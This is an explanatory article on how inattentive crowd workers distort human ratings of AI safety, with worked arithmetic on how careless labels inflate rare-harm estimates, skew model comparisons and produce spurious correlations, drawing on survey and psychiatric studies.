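# Inattentive crowd workers and spurious correlations in human evaluations of AI safety

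## Who rates AI safety, and what counts as inattention

In human evaluations of AI safety, paid raters judge whether an AI system's answer is harmful, how harmful it is, or which of two answers is better. Developers use these judgments to compare systems, decide what a system should refuse, and train new versions. Many raters are online workers who judge dozens or hundreds of short texts for modest pay, and some of them answer without reading. Survey researchers have studied this habit for decades, mostly in personality, attitude and health questionnaires. Far fewer studies have looked for it in AI ratings, so much of what can be said about inattentive AI raters is inferred from survey research.

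### What raters do

The simplest job is scoring a text for harm. For *Pluralis v0.1* (2026), a benchmark of AI risk across languages and countries, three bilingual raters who have lived in the place concerned mark each model response Safe, Unsafe or Unsure, and anyone who picks Unsure has to explain why in writing. Other projects use a finer scale. In *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), 100 people scored the same 150 prompts from 0 (a question about the weather in Seattle) to 100 (a question about how to traffic children across borders). They judged requests to an AI system rather than its outputs, but the work is otherwise much the same. The number of raters per text varies widely, and *DICES Dataset* (2023) has 123 for each of 350 chatbot conversations. Where a majority of three decides, one careless rater determines the result whenever the other two differ, but one among 123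 has little effect.

In red-teaming, workers write prompts meant to provoke a harmful output and then judge whether the attempt succeeded. A careless prompt that any system would refuse makes the system look safer than it is, while a hasty judgment of the reply could err in either direction. Both effects are inferred rather than measured. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that many ratings express no real preference and extend the argument to red-team harm ratings, but they ran their experiments on other data.

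In preference work, a rater sees two or more outputs and picks the better one, or scores each. The developer uses these preference data to train a reward model, which predicts the outputs people will prefer, and then tunes the AI system towards outputs that the reward model scores highly. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The rater's task has no answer key, which *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) treats as the central difficulty in monitoring raters. A rater who prefers the shorter of two decent answers may just like short answers, whereas one who scores a request for car-bomb targets as benign is plainly wrong.

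### How raters find the work, and what it pays

The best-studied source of raters is Amazon Mechanical Turk (MTurk), an online labour market that Amazon launched in 2005. Keith, Tay and Harms (2017) describe how it works in *Systems Perspective of Amazon Mechanical Turk for Organizational Research*. A requester posts a task with a fixed price, a time limit and any entry requirements. Workers who qualify can take the task, and the requester accepts or rejects the work they submit and pays for what is accepted. Requesters can also let the system approve all submissions after a set delay.

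Prolific and CloudResearch Connect are newer marketplaces that regularly screen their members for careless answers. They also set higher minimum pay. Kay (2025) reports in *Why you shouldn't trust data collected on MTurk* that the minimum is $8.00 an hour on Prolific and $6.50 an hour on Connect, compared with one cent per task on MTurk. Some AI projects instead recruit raters through a vendor, including *Pluralis v0.1* and the large preference dataset in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025).

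A fixed price per task rewards speed. At five cents a rating, a worker who spends thirty seconds on each output earns $6 an hour, while one who spends five seconds earns $36. Quoted hourly rates are often based on a fixed payment and an expected completion time. Kay's participants got $1.15 for a survey, which comes to $8.00 an hour at the expected pace and $16.00 for anyone who clicked through in half the time. The threat of rejection is supposed to discourage rushing, but a requester can only reject bad work after recognising it, which is hard without an answer key. *The Impact of Individual Factors on Careless Responding* reviews research which found that people on crowdsourcing platforms frequently use strategies to minimise the time and effort they give in exchange for their pay.

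Evidence on whether higher pay improves the quality of crowd work is mixed but mostly discouraging. Saravanos, Zervoudakis and colleagues (2021), in *The Hidden Cost of Using Amazon Mechanical Turk for Research*, reviewed earlier experiments and found that most showed no link between pay and quality. In one, workers offered 2, 10 or 50 cents for the same five-minute task produced data of similar quality. A smaller number of studies found that higher pay helped. In their own study, Saravanos and colleagues paid top-rated workers more than $22 an hour, and over a fifth still failed at least one attention check. None of these experiments involved rating AI outputs. One plausible explanation is that workers paid a fixed amount per task can still earn more per hour by rushing, even when that amount is higher.

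### What careless responding is

Careless responding means answering without reading or thinking enough for the answer to reflect the question. Psychologists also call it inattentive or insufficient-effort responding. In *More than just noise*, Ertuna, Kaya-Uyanik and Gençaslan (2026) explain it by the effort a proper answer takes. The respondent has to read the item, recall what they know about it, form a judgment, and fit that judgment to the scale. People who lack the will or the energy settle for an answer that looks acceptable, and in extreme cases they ignore the content entirely. Conscientious people do it less, but it is more a state than a trait, so the same person can rate well one hour and badly the next.

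Careless answers often follow a pattern. Some workers click at random, but others give the same answer to every item (straightlining) or cycle through a small set of neighbouring answers to avoid looking like straightliners, which Kay calls bandlining. In a preference task, the equivalent shortcut is always choosing the output on the left. Skimmers read only part of each output, perhaps the opening line, and judge the whole from that. Alarcon and Lee (2022), in *The Relationship of Insufficient Effort Responding and Response Styles*, consider patterned answers more damaging than random ones because a pattern can distort the correlations between measures.

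Attention can also fade during a session. Ertuna and colleagues cite studies in which people answered faster, and with less variation, the further they got into a long questionnaire. AI rating sessions are long too. The PluriHarms raters answered 60 questions about their values, personality and knowledge of AI before they started on the 150 prompts. The median time for the whole session was 65 minutes, which leaves at most 26 seconds per prompt. Li and colleagues shuffled the prompts for each person, so any fading did not always affect the same prompts, but shuffling does not stop attention from fading.

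### What it is easy to mistake it for

Many other things can produce ratings that look identical to those of inattentive workers. *Data quality in online human-subjects research* distinguishes inattentive respondents from dishonest ones, from people who don't understand the instructions, and from people whose answers change over time. AI ratings need a few more distinctions.

Raters who have read the same prompt can honestly disagree about it. One PluriHarms prompt asks which objects the academic literature most often documents in self-harm incidents. A rater who thinks of a person at risk might give it 80, while one who thinks of a graduate student might give it 15. Alarcon and Lee warn that some statistical screens flag people merely for being unusual, so these screens can exclude sincere minority views along with careless answers.

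Raters who have no opinion may also give inconsistent scores, even when they are paying attention. In the data of Ghafouri and colleagues, one rater saw a user write "Hello" and the system reply with a friendly greeting, and scored the exchange 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. The rater may have had no view about the greeting to express. But someone who was not reading could give the same three scores, and the two cases cannot be distinguished from the scores alone. Ghafouri and colleagues respond that such inconsistencies persist among raters who pass attention checks (items planted to reveal whether a respondent is reading). This weakens the inattention explanation but does not rule it out, since a rater can pass a check and skim the next ten items.

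A rater may misunderstand the task but still work carefully. A rater who wrongly takes 100 to mean "perfectly safe" will score a bomb-making request at 3 every time. In a milder case, one rater reads "helpful" as "informative", another reads it as "comforting", and each applies their reading consistently.

Fraud concerns who is answering, or what they claim about themselves. Someone who uses a virtual private network to pose as a resident of Seoul and get a job rating outputs for Korean users may read every word and still give ratings that are useless for that purpose. *Data quality in online crowdsourced surveys* describes US federal indictments over a scheme that paid people to impersonate legitimate survey takers.

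Raters may also submit answers written by software, for example by pasting both outputs into a chatbot and submitting its choice. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* removed some raters partly because they were suspected of using AI tools to write the required explanations. Such answers can look better than honest ones. *Chatbots Are Undermining Crowdsourced Research in the Behavioral Sciences* reports keystroke records from 928 Prolific participants in mid-2025. About 9% submitted text that they had evidently not typed themselves. Those participants outscored the others by up to 1.5 standard deviations, but their questionnaire answers were less consistent.

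### How common it is

Published estimates of the share of inattentive respondents range from 3% to 97%. Ertuna and colleagues give a range of 3% to 46% across the survey literature, with 8% to 12% as the usual figure for research samples. Kay cites the highest estimates, 74% and 97%, both from MTurk. In the Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots*, Sulik, a researcher who co-wrote a reply to the work behind the 97% figure, objects that it rests on raw MTurk data without even basic quality checks. He expects 5% to 10% junk, depending on the platform.

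In Kay's own test, participants rated themselves on 27 pairs of opposite statements, such as "I talk a lot" and "I rarely talk". An attentive person who agrees with one should disagree with the other, so someone whose answers are positively correlated across the pairs was probably not reading the statements.

| Sample | Test | Share failing | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| MTurk, open to all, 2024 (400 people) | Opposites answered alike | 48% | Kay |
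| The same 400 people | At least one of three common checks | 47% | Kay |
| MTurk, experienced workers with high approval, 2024 (600) | Opposites answered alike | 43% | Kay |
| The same 600 people | At least one of three common checks | 61% | Kay |
| Connect, 2024 (100) | Opposites answered alike | 1% | Kay |
| Prolific, 2024 (100) | Opposites answered alike | 0% | Kay |
| MTurk, top-rated workers, 2019–20 (564) | At least one of three checks | 22% | Saravanos and colleagues |
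| Turkish students, on paper, 2024–25 (1,112) | One item naming the answer to choose | 11% | Ertuna and colleagues |
| Prolific, scoring prompts for harm (108) | Any of three items naming the range to choose | 7% | Li and colleagues |

Attention varies by platform. *Evaluating mobile-based data collection for crowdsourcing behavioral research* also reports better results on Prolific than on MTurk, with participants passing an average of 2.79 and 2.28 out of three attention checks, respectively. Some caution is warranted because OConnel et al. (2025) note that Prolific funded two comparisons that favoured it, while CloudResearch sponsored a study that reached a different result. Kay's funding came from a college. Small samples also limit precision, since a sample of 100 with no failures is still compatible with a true failure rate of around 3%.

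How inattention is measured matters about as much as who is sampled. Kay's experienced workers did slightly better than the open sample on the opposites test and considerably worse on the common checks. Someone clicking at random would fail the opposites test only about half the time, so it misses some careless people. The 22% in Saravanos and colleagues' sample may include some attentive people, because most of it comes from an "honesty check" that people failed unless they strongly agreed, twice, that they had paid enough attention. A scrupulous person might merely agree. The logic and timing checks in the same study each caught about 5%.

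Only the last row of the table concerns AI, and its raters had already passed a qualifying round. The 350 or more raters removed in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* had failed multiple quality or performance checks, which people can fail for reasons other than inattention. A few percent to 10% seems a fair working guess for the share of inattentive raters in AI evaluations on a well-screened platform. The share could be several times higher among unscreened MTurk workers.

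### Spurious correlation, and what noise normally does

A correlation measures how much two quantities tend to rise and fall together, on a scale from −1 to 1, where 0 means no such tendency. It is spurious when it comes from how the data were produced rather than from a relation between the quantities themselves. Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, notes that language researchers use the term in competing senses, and illustrates the causal one with an example. If the reviewers in a dataset happen to like pizza, the word "pizza" will correlate with positive reviews, but changing "the pizza was amazing" to "the movie was amazing" doesn't make the review any less positive. Similarly, a correlation between the length of outputs and their harm scores is spurious if making an output longer would not make it more harmful. Eisenstein concludes that no formula can identify spurious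 correlations without knowledge of the subject.

Careless answers would seem unlikely to create correlations of any kind. Suppose attentive raters score outputs for harm and for rudeness, and the two scores correlate at *r*. Now let a share *c* of all the ratings come from people who answer both questions at random, with the same average and the same spread as everyone else. Their answers contribute their full share of the spread and nothing to the tendency of the scores to move together, so the correlation in the combined data is

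(1 − *c*) × *r*.

If *r* is 0.50 and a fifth of the ratings are careless, the observed correlation is 0.40. If *r* is zero, the observed correlation is also zero, apart from chance fluctuations that shrink as the sample grows. Noise of this sort weakens real correlations but does not create false ones, so many researchers have regarded inattention as a nuisance that makes their findings conservative. Ertuna and colleagues found such weakening in their questionnaire data, where correlations with related scales rose modestly after they dropped the careless respondents.

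In Kay's MTurk data, however, 26 of the 27 pairs of opposites correlated positively, so carelessness had reversed the true relations, not just weakened them. *Careless Responding* argues that leaving careless participants in the data will frequently produce false or inflated findings. The formula above holds only if careless and attentive answers have the same average. This condition fails when most truthful answers sit near one end of the scale, as they do when people rate mostly harmless outputs for harm, because random clicking has a different average.

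## Why careless answers inflate rare harms

Suppose raters label each output "harmful" or "safe", and attentive raters never get it wrong. Let *p* be the true harm rate, *c* the share of ratings that are careless, and *g* the chance that a careless rater answers "harmful". Careless raters haven't read the output, so *g* is the same for a bomb recipe and a pancake recipe. The observed harm rate is then

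(1 − *c*)*p* + *cg*.

Suppose a model gives harmful answers 2% of the time, and 10% of the ratings come from people who click at random, so *g* is 50%. Out of 1,000 ratings, the 900 attentive ones include 18 "harmful" labels, and the 100 careless ones include 50. The observed rate is 6.8%, more than three times the true rate, and only 18 of the 68 "harmful" labels (about 26%) come from someone who read the output.

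False flags and misses don't cancel out, because there are so few harmful outputs to miss. Of the 100 outputs that the careless raters judged, about 98 were safe and 2 were harmful. Raters clicking at random would wrongly flag about 49 of the safe ones and miss one of the harmful ones. If a developer collected the flagged outputs to train a safety filter, most of them would be harmless.

The rarer a harm is, the fewer careless answers it takes to inflate its measured rate. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) applies a more general version of the formula at Pinterest, where a language model labels a daily sample of posts to estimate how often users see content that breaks the rules. If one view in 1,000 breaks a rule, a labeller that wrongly flags one harmless item in 1,000 makes about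 half of all flags false. Human raters would reach that level if two ratings in 1,000 came from people clicking at random. Pinterest's expert reviewers usually find that the falsely flagged items are borderline, so an inflated figure still reflects unpleasant content, whereas careless raters can flag anything, including plainly harmless items.

### Rare behaviours in surveys

The formula is arithmetic, but it matters only if careless people claim rare things more often than they are true. The evidence that they do comes from surveys, so applying it to people who rate AI outputs is an inference.

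In May 2020 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention asked Americans how they were cleaning during the pandemic. About 4% said they had drunk or gargled diluted bleach to ward off COVID-19. *Did people really drink bleach to prevent COVID-19?* (Litman, Rosen and colleagues, 2023) repeated the survey in summer 2020 with two samples totalling 1,288 people, and added questions that attentive people almost never get wrong. For example, 5.8% of those asked whether they had ever suffered a fatal heart attack said yes.

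The bleach figure was 4% again. In the first sample, however, 38% of the 140 people who failed a check said they had drunk or gargled bleach, soapy water or household cleaner, compared with 1.3% of the 460 who passed. With those numbers (*c* = 23%, *g* = 38%, *p* = 1.3%), the formula gives about 10% of the whole sample reporting at least one of the three, with nine in ten of those reports coming from people who failed.

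In the second sample, 12 people who had passed the checks still reported swallowing or gargling a cleaning product, so Litman and colleagues asked them again. Nine took it back and two said it had been unintentional. The last, a 20-year-old with four children, claimed to weigh 1,900 pounds and described the cleaning method as "YXgyvuguhih". CloudResearch, which employs some of these researchers, has a commercial interest in screening, but that doesn't easily explain the retractions. A fairer objection is that some people who failed the checks lie or say yes to everything, so the 38% isn't a pure measure of inattention.

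Researchers have known about the problem since the 1970s. Litman and colleagues recount that Petzel and colleagues asked respondents then about a drug that did not exist, and 4% said they had used it. In a large study of American adolescents, 253 said they had used an artificial limb for more than a year, but interviewers who met them could confirm only two cases. Some of those teenagers were presumably joking, which inflates the rate of a rare outcome just as answering without reading the question does.

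Two more sources let us compare rare and common answers. RADARS System's *Rates of Abuse for Opioids with Low Dispensing are Overestimated* (2018) examined paper forms on which people entering addiction treatment tick the opioids they have recently used to get high. It excluded the 2.8% of forms that looked careless. Pew Research Center's *Online opt-in polls can produce misleading results* compares polls that anyone can join online with a panel recruited from random home addresses.

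| Claim | Raw rate | Rate after screening, or from a better source | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drank or gargled diluted bleach against COVID-19 | 4% | 0% | Litman and colleagues, second sample |
| Has a licence to operate a nuclear submarine (adults under 30) | 12% | About 0% | Pew Research Center |
| Agrees that the Holocaust is a myth (adults under 30) | 20% | 3% | Pew Research Center |
| Used transmucosal fentanyl, a rarely dispensed opioid | 1.8% | 1.0% | RADARS System |
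| Used immediate-release morphine | 5.1% | 3.4% | RADARS System |
| Used immediate-release oxycodone | 21.9% | 20.3% | RADARS System |

The opioid figures show the pattern most directly, since the same careless forms raised the rate for the rarest drug by 85% and the rate for the most common by 8%. But the figures are somewhat circular, because a form counted as careless if the respondent ticked 24 or more opioids, or nine or more in a row, so removing those forms was bound to lower the rates. Some of the forms may also have come from people who really had used that many drugs. The Holocaust comparison uses two separate polls, which may have differed in other ways.

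Not every survey shows much inflation. *Sources of Error in Substance Use Prevalence Surveys* describes work by Farrell and colleagues, who excluded respondents who gave many inconsistent answers or claimed to use a fictitious drug, and judged that this had minimal effect on their estimates. This fits the formula if few people were careless or if use of the drugs was fairly common.

Ordinary mistakes can distort results as much as carelessness when the group of interest is small. In *The Perils of Cherry Picking Low Frequency Events in Large Sample Surveys*, Ansolabehere, Luks and Schaffner imagine a survey of 19,500 US citizens and 500 non-citizens in which one citizen in 1,000 ticks the wrong citizenship box. About 19 citizens are then counted as non-citizens. If 70% of citizens vote, 13 of them will look like non-citizens who voted illegally, even if no real non-citizen voted. They argue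 that errors of this size fully account for a published claim that non-citizens vote in US elections.

### When carelessness hides harm

The observed rate minus the true rate is *c*(*g* − *p*). Carelessness therefore raises the observed rate of harm when careless raters answer "harmful" more often than harm occurs, and lowers it when they give that answer less often. The table below gives the observed rate when a tenth of the ratings are careless.

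| How careless raters answer | *g* | Observed rate if 2% of outputs are harmful | Observed rate if 80% are harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always "safe" | 0% | 1.8% | 72.0% |
| At random among "safe", "unsafe" and "unsure" | 33% | 5.1% | 75.3% |
| At random between "safe" and "harmful" | 50% | 6.8% | 77.0% |
| "Harmful" four times in five | 80% | 9.8% | 80.0% |
| Always "harmful" | 100% | 11.8% | 82.0% |

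Some careless raters may always click "safe", since someone who has seen thirty harmless outputs in a row may stop looking. They lower the measured rate of harm, but only slightly when harm is rare. If 10% of raters do this, a 2% rate becomes 1.8%. Their errors would cancel those of the random clickers only if 24 out of every 25 careless raters always clicked "safe".

When most outputs are harmful, as they could be with a set of adversarial prompts that usually succeed, random clicking makes a model look safer than it is. Litman and colleagues saw the equivalent in their survey, where people who failed the checks over-reported drinking bleach but under-reported extra housecleaning, which most attentive people had done. A developer who tests the same model on everyday and adversarial prompts may therefore overestimate how often it causes harm on the everyday prompts and underestimate it on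 the adversarial ones.

Careless respondents may not click at random. In *Assessing the Risks to Online Polls From Bogus Respondents*, Kennedy, Hatley and colleagues (2020) analysed more than 60,000 interviews from six online sources and classed 4% to 7% of respondents in the opt-in and crowdsourced samples as bogus. Of the respondents they flagged, 78% approved of Donald Trump's performance as president and 84% approved of the 2010 health care law, an unlikely combination. Part of this pattern results from the flagging method, because approving of everything was one ground for being flagged. But among people flagged for taking the survey more than once, 80% approved of the law even after those who approved of everything were excluded. A follow-up experiment shuffled the order of the options and showed that people who approved of everything were seeking out the positive answer, not just clicking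 the first one.

If careless raters of AI outputs also tend to answer yes, the measured rate of harm will depend on how the question is worded. Suppose 10% of answers come from careless raters, who say yes 80% of the time, and the rest are correct. If 2% of responses are actually harmful, the measured rate will be 9.8% when raters are asked "Is this response harmful?" but 3.8% when they are asked "Is this response safe?"

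### Scores from 0 to 100

On a numerical scale, random answers pull the average towards the middle. If attentive raters give an average of *m*, and a fraction *c* of raters are careless and choose any number from 0 to 100 with equal chance, the observed average is (1 − *c*)*m* + 50*c*. With 10% carelessness, an attentive average of 5 rises to 9.5, while 60 falls to 59 and 90 falls to 86. Careless answers also inflate psychiatric symptom scores, because most people report few symptoms. *Inattentive responding can induce spurious associations between task behaviour and symptom measures* (Zorowitz, Solis and colleagues, 2023) reports that the share of participants above a cut-off for mania fell from 13.0% to 4.0% after careless respondents were removed.

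Careless raters may cluster their answers at one point on the scale. Those who leave a slider where it starts pull the average towards that point, which inflates estimates of rare harms if the slider starts at 50 and lowers them if it starts at 0.

Careless answers distort medians much less than means. When a tenth of the scores are random and the typical score is near zero, the median of all the scores sits at roughly the 55th percentile of the attentive scores, usually a point or two above the attentive median. But a median also fails to reflect a sincere minority who see serious harm where most people see none.

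Many analysts turn scores into labels by counting everything above some threshold as harmful. The threshold then determines *g*. With a threshold of 50, a random score counts as harmful half the time, and the original example applies unchanged. Raising the threshold to 80 cuts *g* to 20%. If 2% of outputs truly belong above 80, the measured rate would then be 3.8%.

### Comparing two models

Developers often care more about whether one model is safer than another than about either model's exact harm rate. If 10% of each model's ratings are random clicks, true harm rates of 1% and 4% appear as 5.9% and 8.6%. The second model is four times as harmful as the first but looks only about one and a half times as harmful. The gap in percentage points hardly changes, from 3 to 2.7, because the random clicks add the same five points to both rates.

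Carelessness that is equal across models therefore doesn't change their ranking, but it does make the difference between them harder to detect. By the usual standards (a 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference), a developer would need about 420 independent ratings of each model if every rater were attentive, and about 1,440 if a tenth were careless.

Unequal carelessness is worse because it can create a difference where there is none. Suppose two models are both harmful 2% of the time, but 5% of the first model's ratings are careless and 15% of the second's. If careless raters answer "harmful" half the time, the models will appear to be harmful 4.4% and 9.2% of the time. With 1,000 ratings of each model, this false gap is already more than four times its standard error, and collecting more ratings only makes it look more certain. The ranking can also flip. A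 model that is harmful 1% of the time, with 15% careless ratings, would appear harmful more often (8.4%) than a model that is harmful 4% of the time, with 5% careless ratings (6.3%).

This could easily happen if raters judged the models in different weeks, or if the developer used a different vendor for each. Shuffling both models' outputs into one queue for the same raters removes those causes, but raters may still skim one model's answers more often if they are much longer. To guard against false changes over time, Dobi and colleagues label the same items again when measured harm suddenly rises, before accepting that the rise is real.

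In principle, a developer can undo the inflation by subtracting *cg* from the observed rate and dividing by 1 − *c*. In the original example, (6.8% − 5%) ÷ 0.9 gives back 2%. This is a special case of a correction Rogan and Gladen published in 1978, which epidemiologists use for imperfect tests. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends the Rogan–Gladen correction when a language model, rather than a person, judges AI outputs. Dobi and colleagues apply it once the false-positive rate reaches about a tenth of the measured rate. In the original example, the false-positive rate is nearly three quarters of the measured rate.

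The correction is unreliable when harm is rare, because it subtracts one small number from another. Suppose the developer believes that 10% of raters are careless. The corrected harm rate is 3.1% if the true share is 12%, and 0.9% if it is 8%. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) shows that correcting two models' results with the same error rates systematically biases the comparison between them if the judge errs at different rates on each. That paper studies automated judges, but the algebra is the same for careless people.

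### What majority voting repairs

Many projects collect three or five ratings of each output and go with the majority. If a tenth of the ratings are careless and random, each rating has a 5% chance of being wrong. A majority of three is wrong when at least two of them are:

3 × 0.05² × 0.95 + 0.05³ ≈ 0.7%.

If three raters judge each item and the majority decides, a true harm rate of 2% appears as 2.7%, compared with 6.8% for single ratings. With five raters, it appears as 2.1%. Voting therefore works very well when carelessness is moderate, harms are not too rare, and raters make their mistakes independently.

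Majority voting works less well when many ratings are careless or the harm is very rare. If 30% of ratings are careless, which is plausible on an unscreened platform, a true rate of 2% appears as 7.8% with three raters and 4.6% with five. If only one output in 1,000 is harmful, three raters with 10% carelessness still inflate the rate about eightfold. The inflation is worse if a cautious developer counts an output as harmful when *any* of three raters flags it. With 10% carelessness, a true rate of 2% then appears as 16%.

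Careless ratings also tend to cluster. If the same three people rate a whole batch of outputs, and a careless person stays careless throughout, about 2.8% of batches will have at least two careless raters. In those batches, a quarter or more of the safe outputs will get a "harmful" majority. The average error across all batches is still 0.7%, but a model whose outputs all landed in one of those batches would look much less safe than it is. Shared shortcuts raise the error rate further. If every careless rater flags a history essay because it opens with the word "bomb", the majority will wrongly call it harmful nearly four times as often as it would if careless raters clicked at random.

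Even attentive raters make mistakes, and voting cannot correct the ones they share. People looking for something rare tend to miss it, which psychologists call the prevalence effect. Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026), in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, reanalysed an experiment in which students sorted images of white blood cells into cancerous and non-cancerous. When 10% of the images were cancerous, the students missed 51% of the cancerous ones. The crowd's miss rate rose as Epping and colleagues went from one vote to seven. This is expected because, if each rater spots a harmful item with probability *a*, a majority of three spots it with probability *a*³ + 3*a*²(1 − *a*), which is lower than *a* whenever *a* is below one half.

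A bomb recipe is easier to recognise than a cancerous cell, so raters of AI outputs may miss far less. Feedback can also help. In a field experiment on a medical labelling platform, Epping and colleagues reduced misses by making half of the feedback images cancerous instead of a fifth. But misses and careless flags can offset each other, which makes the estimated harm rate look accurate. Suppose attentive raters miss half of the harmful outputs, a tenth of the ratings are random, and three raters decide by majority vote. A true harm rate of 2% then appears as 1.7%, although the vote misses half of the harmful outputs and about two in five of the outputs it flags are safe.

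## How careless raters create false correlations

Suppose a developer wants to know whether people who have paranoid thoughts are worse at judging harm. Raters fill in a questionnaire about paranoia and then label outputs for which the right answer is obvious. Among attentive raters, paranoia scores are unrelated to labelling accuracy. Careless raters get high paranoia scores because they click anywhere on the scale, when most truthful answers would be "never". They also get many labels wrong. In the combined data, people with high paranoia scores are worse at labelling, although paranoia had no effect on anyone's labels.

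### Mixing two groups

Let *c* be the share of careless raters. Let δx be the careless raters' average on the first measure minus the attentive raters' average, and let δy be the same difference on the second measure. The correlation between the two measures is their covariance divided by the product of their standard deviations. The covariance is the average, across all raters, of each rater's deviation from the first mean times their deviation from the second.

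The combined mean of the first measure lies *c*δx above the attentive mean. The average attentive rater is therefore *c*δx below the combined mean, and the average careless rater is (1 − *c*)δx above it. The same holds for the second measure. Multiplying the distances and weighting each group by its size gives

(1 − *c*) × *c*δx × *c*δy + *c* × (1 − *c*)δx × (1 − *c*)δy = *c*(1 − *c*)δxδy.

Mixing the groups adds this amount to any covariance within them. It also adds *c*(1 − *c*)δx² to the variance of the first measure and *c*(1 − *c*)δy² to that of the second.

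In the paranoia example, suppose both scores have a variance of 1 within each group and no correlation in either. Careless raters score 2 points higher on paranoia and 1.5 points lower on labelling. If 15% of raters are careless, the covariance is 0.15 × 0.85 × 2 × (−1.5) = −0.38, and the variances rise to 1.51 and 1.29. The correlation is then

−0.38 ÷ √(1.51 × 1.29) ≈ −0.27.

With 5% careless, it is −0.12.

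If the two groups have the same average on at least one measure, the added term is zero. Random answers then only weaken real correlations, as in the formula (1 − *c*) × *r* from the first section. If careless raters average higher on both measures, or lower on both, the false correlation is positive.

The added term can also hide a real relation. Suppose paranoid people were better at labelling, with a correlation of 0.45 among attentive raters. With 15% careless raters who answer at random, the real and false parts would cancel, and the developer would observe a correlation of zero. If the true correlation were 0.30, the observed correlation would be about −0.09, which has the wrong sign.

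A larger sample makes the false correlation more likely to be statistically significant, because it brings the estimate closer to −0.12 or −0.27 rather than to zero. The table gives the approximate chance of a significant result in a standard test at the 5% level.

| Careless share | False correlation | 100 raters | 300 raters | 1,000 raters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | −0.03 | 6% | 8% | 15% |
| 5% | −0.12 | 23% | 58% | 98% |
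| 15% | −0.27 | 79% | Over 99% | Over 99% |

If there were no careless raters, every cell would be 5%.

### Psychiatric symptoms and a fishing game

Zorowitz and colleagues demonstrated the effect in psychiatric research, first with simulated participants and then with real ones. Neither they nor the other researchers in this section studied ratings of AI outputs. The formula applies to any two measures, but it does not show how often careless people rating AI outputs differ from attentive ones on both.

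In the simulation, 15% of participants were careless and did worse than the rest on a task. When the symptom was fairly common, careless and attentive people had similar symptom scores, and the correlation between symptoms and performance was −0.01. When the symptom was rare, careless people appeared to have more symptoms than attentive people, and the correlation was −0.31.

In summer 2020, Zorowitz and colleagues recruited 386 people for the real experiment, about half from MTurk and half from Prolific. Participants first answered questionnaires about their symptoms and personality, then played a fishing game. On each of 90 turns, they chose one of three beaches. One beach yielded a fish 80% of the time and the other two 20%, and the best beach changed every 15 turns. Researchers use games like this to study whether people with psychiatric disorders learn from rewards and disappointments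 differently than other people do.

The questionnaires contained four infrequency items (questions to which almost every attentive person gives the same answer). One asked whether participants could lift a one-pound weight, and another asked how much they had worried lately about the 1977 Olympics, which never took place. Eighty-five people (22%) gave an improbable answer to at least one of the four, but only 26 (7%) played the game no better than chance. One possible reason for the gap is that participants earned a bonus for playing well but nothing extra for answering the questionnaires carefully.

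| Scale | Average, attentive | Average, failed an infrequency item | Above clinical cut-off, everyone | Above clinical cut-off, attentive only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hypomania (0–21) | 3.9 | 10.2 | 13.0% | 4.0% |
| Depression (0–21) | 4.8 | 10.7 | 17.4% | 9.3% |
| Anxiety (0–21) | 4.9 | 9.7 | 25.9% | 17.3% |
| Loss of pleasure (0–42) | 8.0 | 10.8 | 17.9% | 14.6% |
| Worry (0–12) | 4.8 | 6.7 | 7.3% | 7.0% |
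| Sensitivity to punishment | 7.7 | 7.9 | No cut-off | No cut-off |
| Sensitivity to reward | 15.7 | 16.2 | No cut-off | No cut-off |

The largest gaps are on hypomania, depression and anxiety, where most people report few symptoms. These gaps are about 1.6, 1.2 and 1.0 standard deviations, so the gap of 2 in the worked example is somewhat high. About 38 of the roughly 50 people above the hypomania cut-off had failed an infrequency item. Among the participants who remained after excluding those who failed, 4.0% were above the cut-off, close to the 5% of the general population who have the condition in a given year. The share above the anxiety cut-off stayed well above the usual 5%, which Zorowitz and colleagues attribute to the pandemic.

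The people who failed an infrequency item can't all have been clicking at random. Their averages on the first three scales were almost exactly the 10.5 that random clicking would give, since each scale has seven questions scored from 0 to 3. But random clicking would give an average of 21 on the loss-of-pleasure scale, and they averaged 10.8. Their answers to different questions on the same scale also agreed quite well, which random answers would not do.

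Part of the explanation is that these people tended to choose options towards the right-hand end of the answer scale. Those options meant more symptoms on the first three scales, but less of the trait on loss of pleasure and sensitivity to punishment. This may be why the two groups scored almost the same on sensitivity to punishment, although its scores were about as skewed as those for hypomania. Skewed scores make it likely that the groups' averages will differ, but the false correlation depends on whether they actually do. Zorowitz and colleagues acknowledge that some of the people they excluded may have been paying attention.

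### Which screen removes the correlations

Zorowitz and colleagues then correlated the seven scales with nine measures of how people played, including accuracy, how often a player switched beaches after catching nothing, and whether a player learned more from successes than from failures. They repeated the analysis under four screening rules.

| Who was excluded | People left | Significant correlations |
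|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 386 | Hypomania, depression and anxiety each correlated with almost every measure of play |
| People playing at chance | 352 | Almost the same pattern |
| People who failed an infrequency item | 301 | Far fewer, especially for depression and anxiety |
| Both groups | 283 | Similar to excluding only those who failed an infrequency item |

Without the infrequency items, a researcher could have published several findings about how depressed people learn, all of which Zorowitz and colleagues judge likely to be spurious. These findings involved measures of theoretical interest, such as the balance between learning from successes and from failures, as well as accuracy, where a reader might suspect a lack of effort. The scales for worry and loss of pleasure, which had more symmetrical scores, produced few significant correlations before screening, even though both traits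 are closely related to anxiety and depression.

Some correlations remained after screening. Participants who were more anxious still switched beaches more often after a failure, which agrees with earlier research. Zorowitz and colleagues ran 63 tests without adjusting for their number, so about three would be significant by chance even if nothing were related. Some of the remaining correlations could be due to chance, but about three chance results can't explain why nearly every measure of play correlated with hypomania, depression and anxiety before screening.

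Excluding people who played at chance did so little because most of them had not failed the infrequency items. The sample sizes imply that between 8 and 16 of the 85 people who failed those items also played at chance. The count is uncertain because the paper reports that 26 people played at chance but that 352 were left after excluding them, and 26 exclusions would leave 360. The game therefore identified at most about one in five of the people whose questionnaires looked careless.

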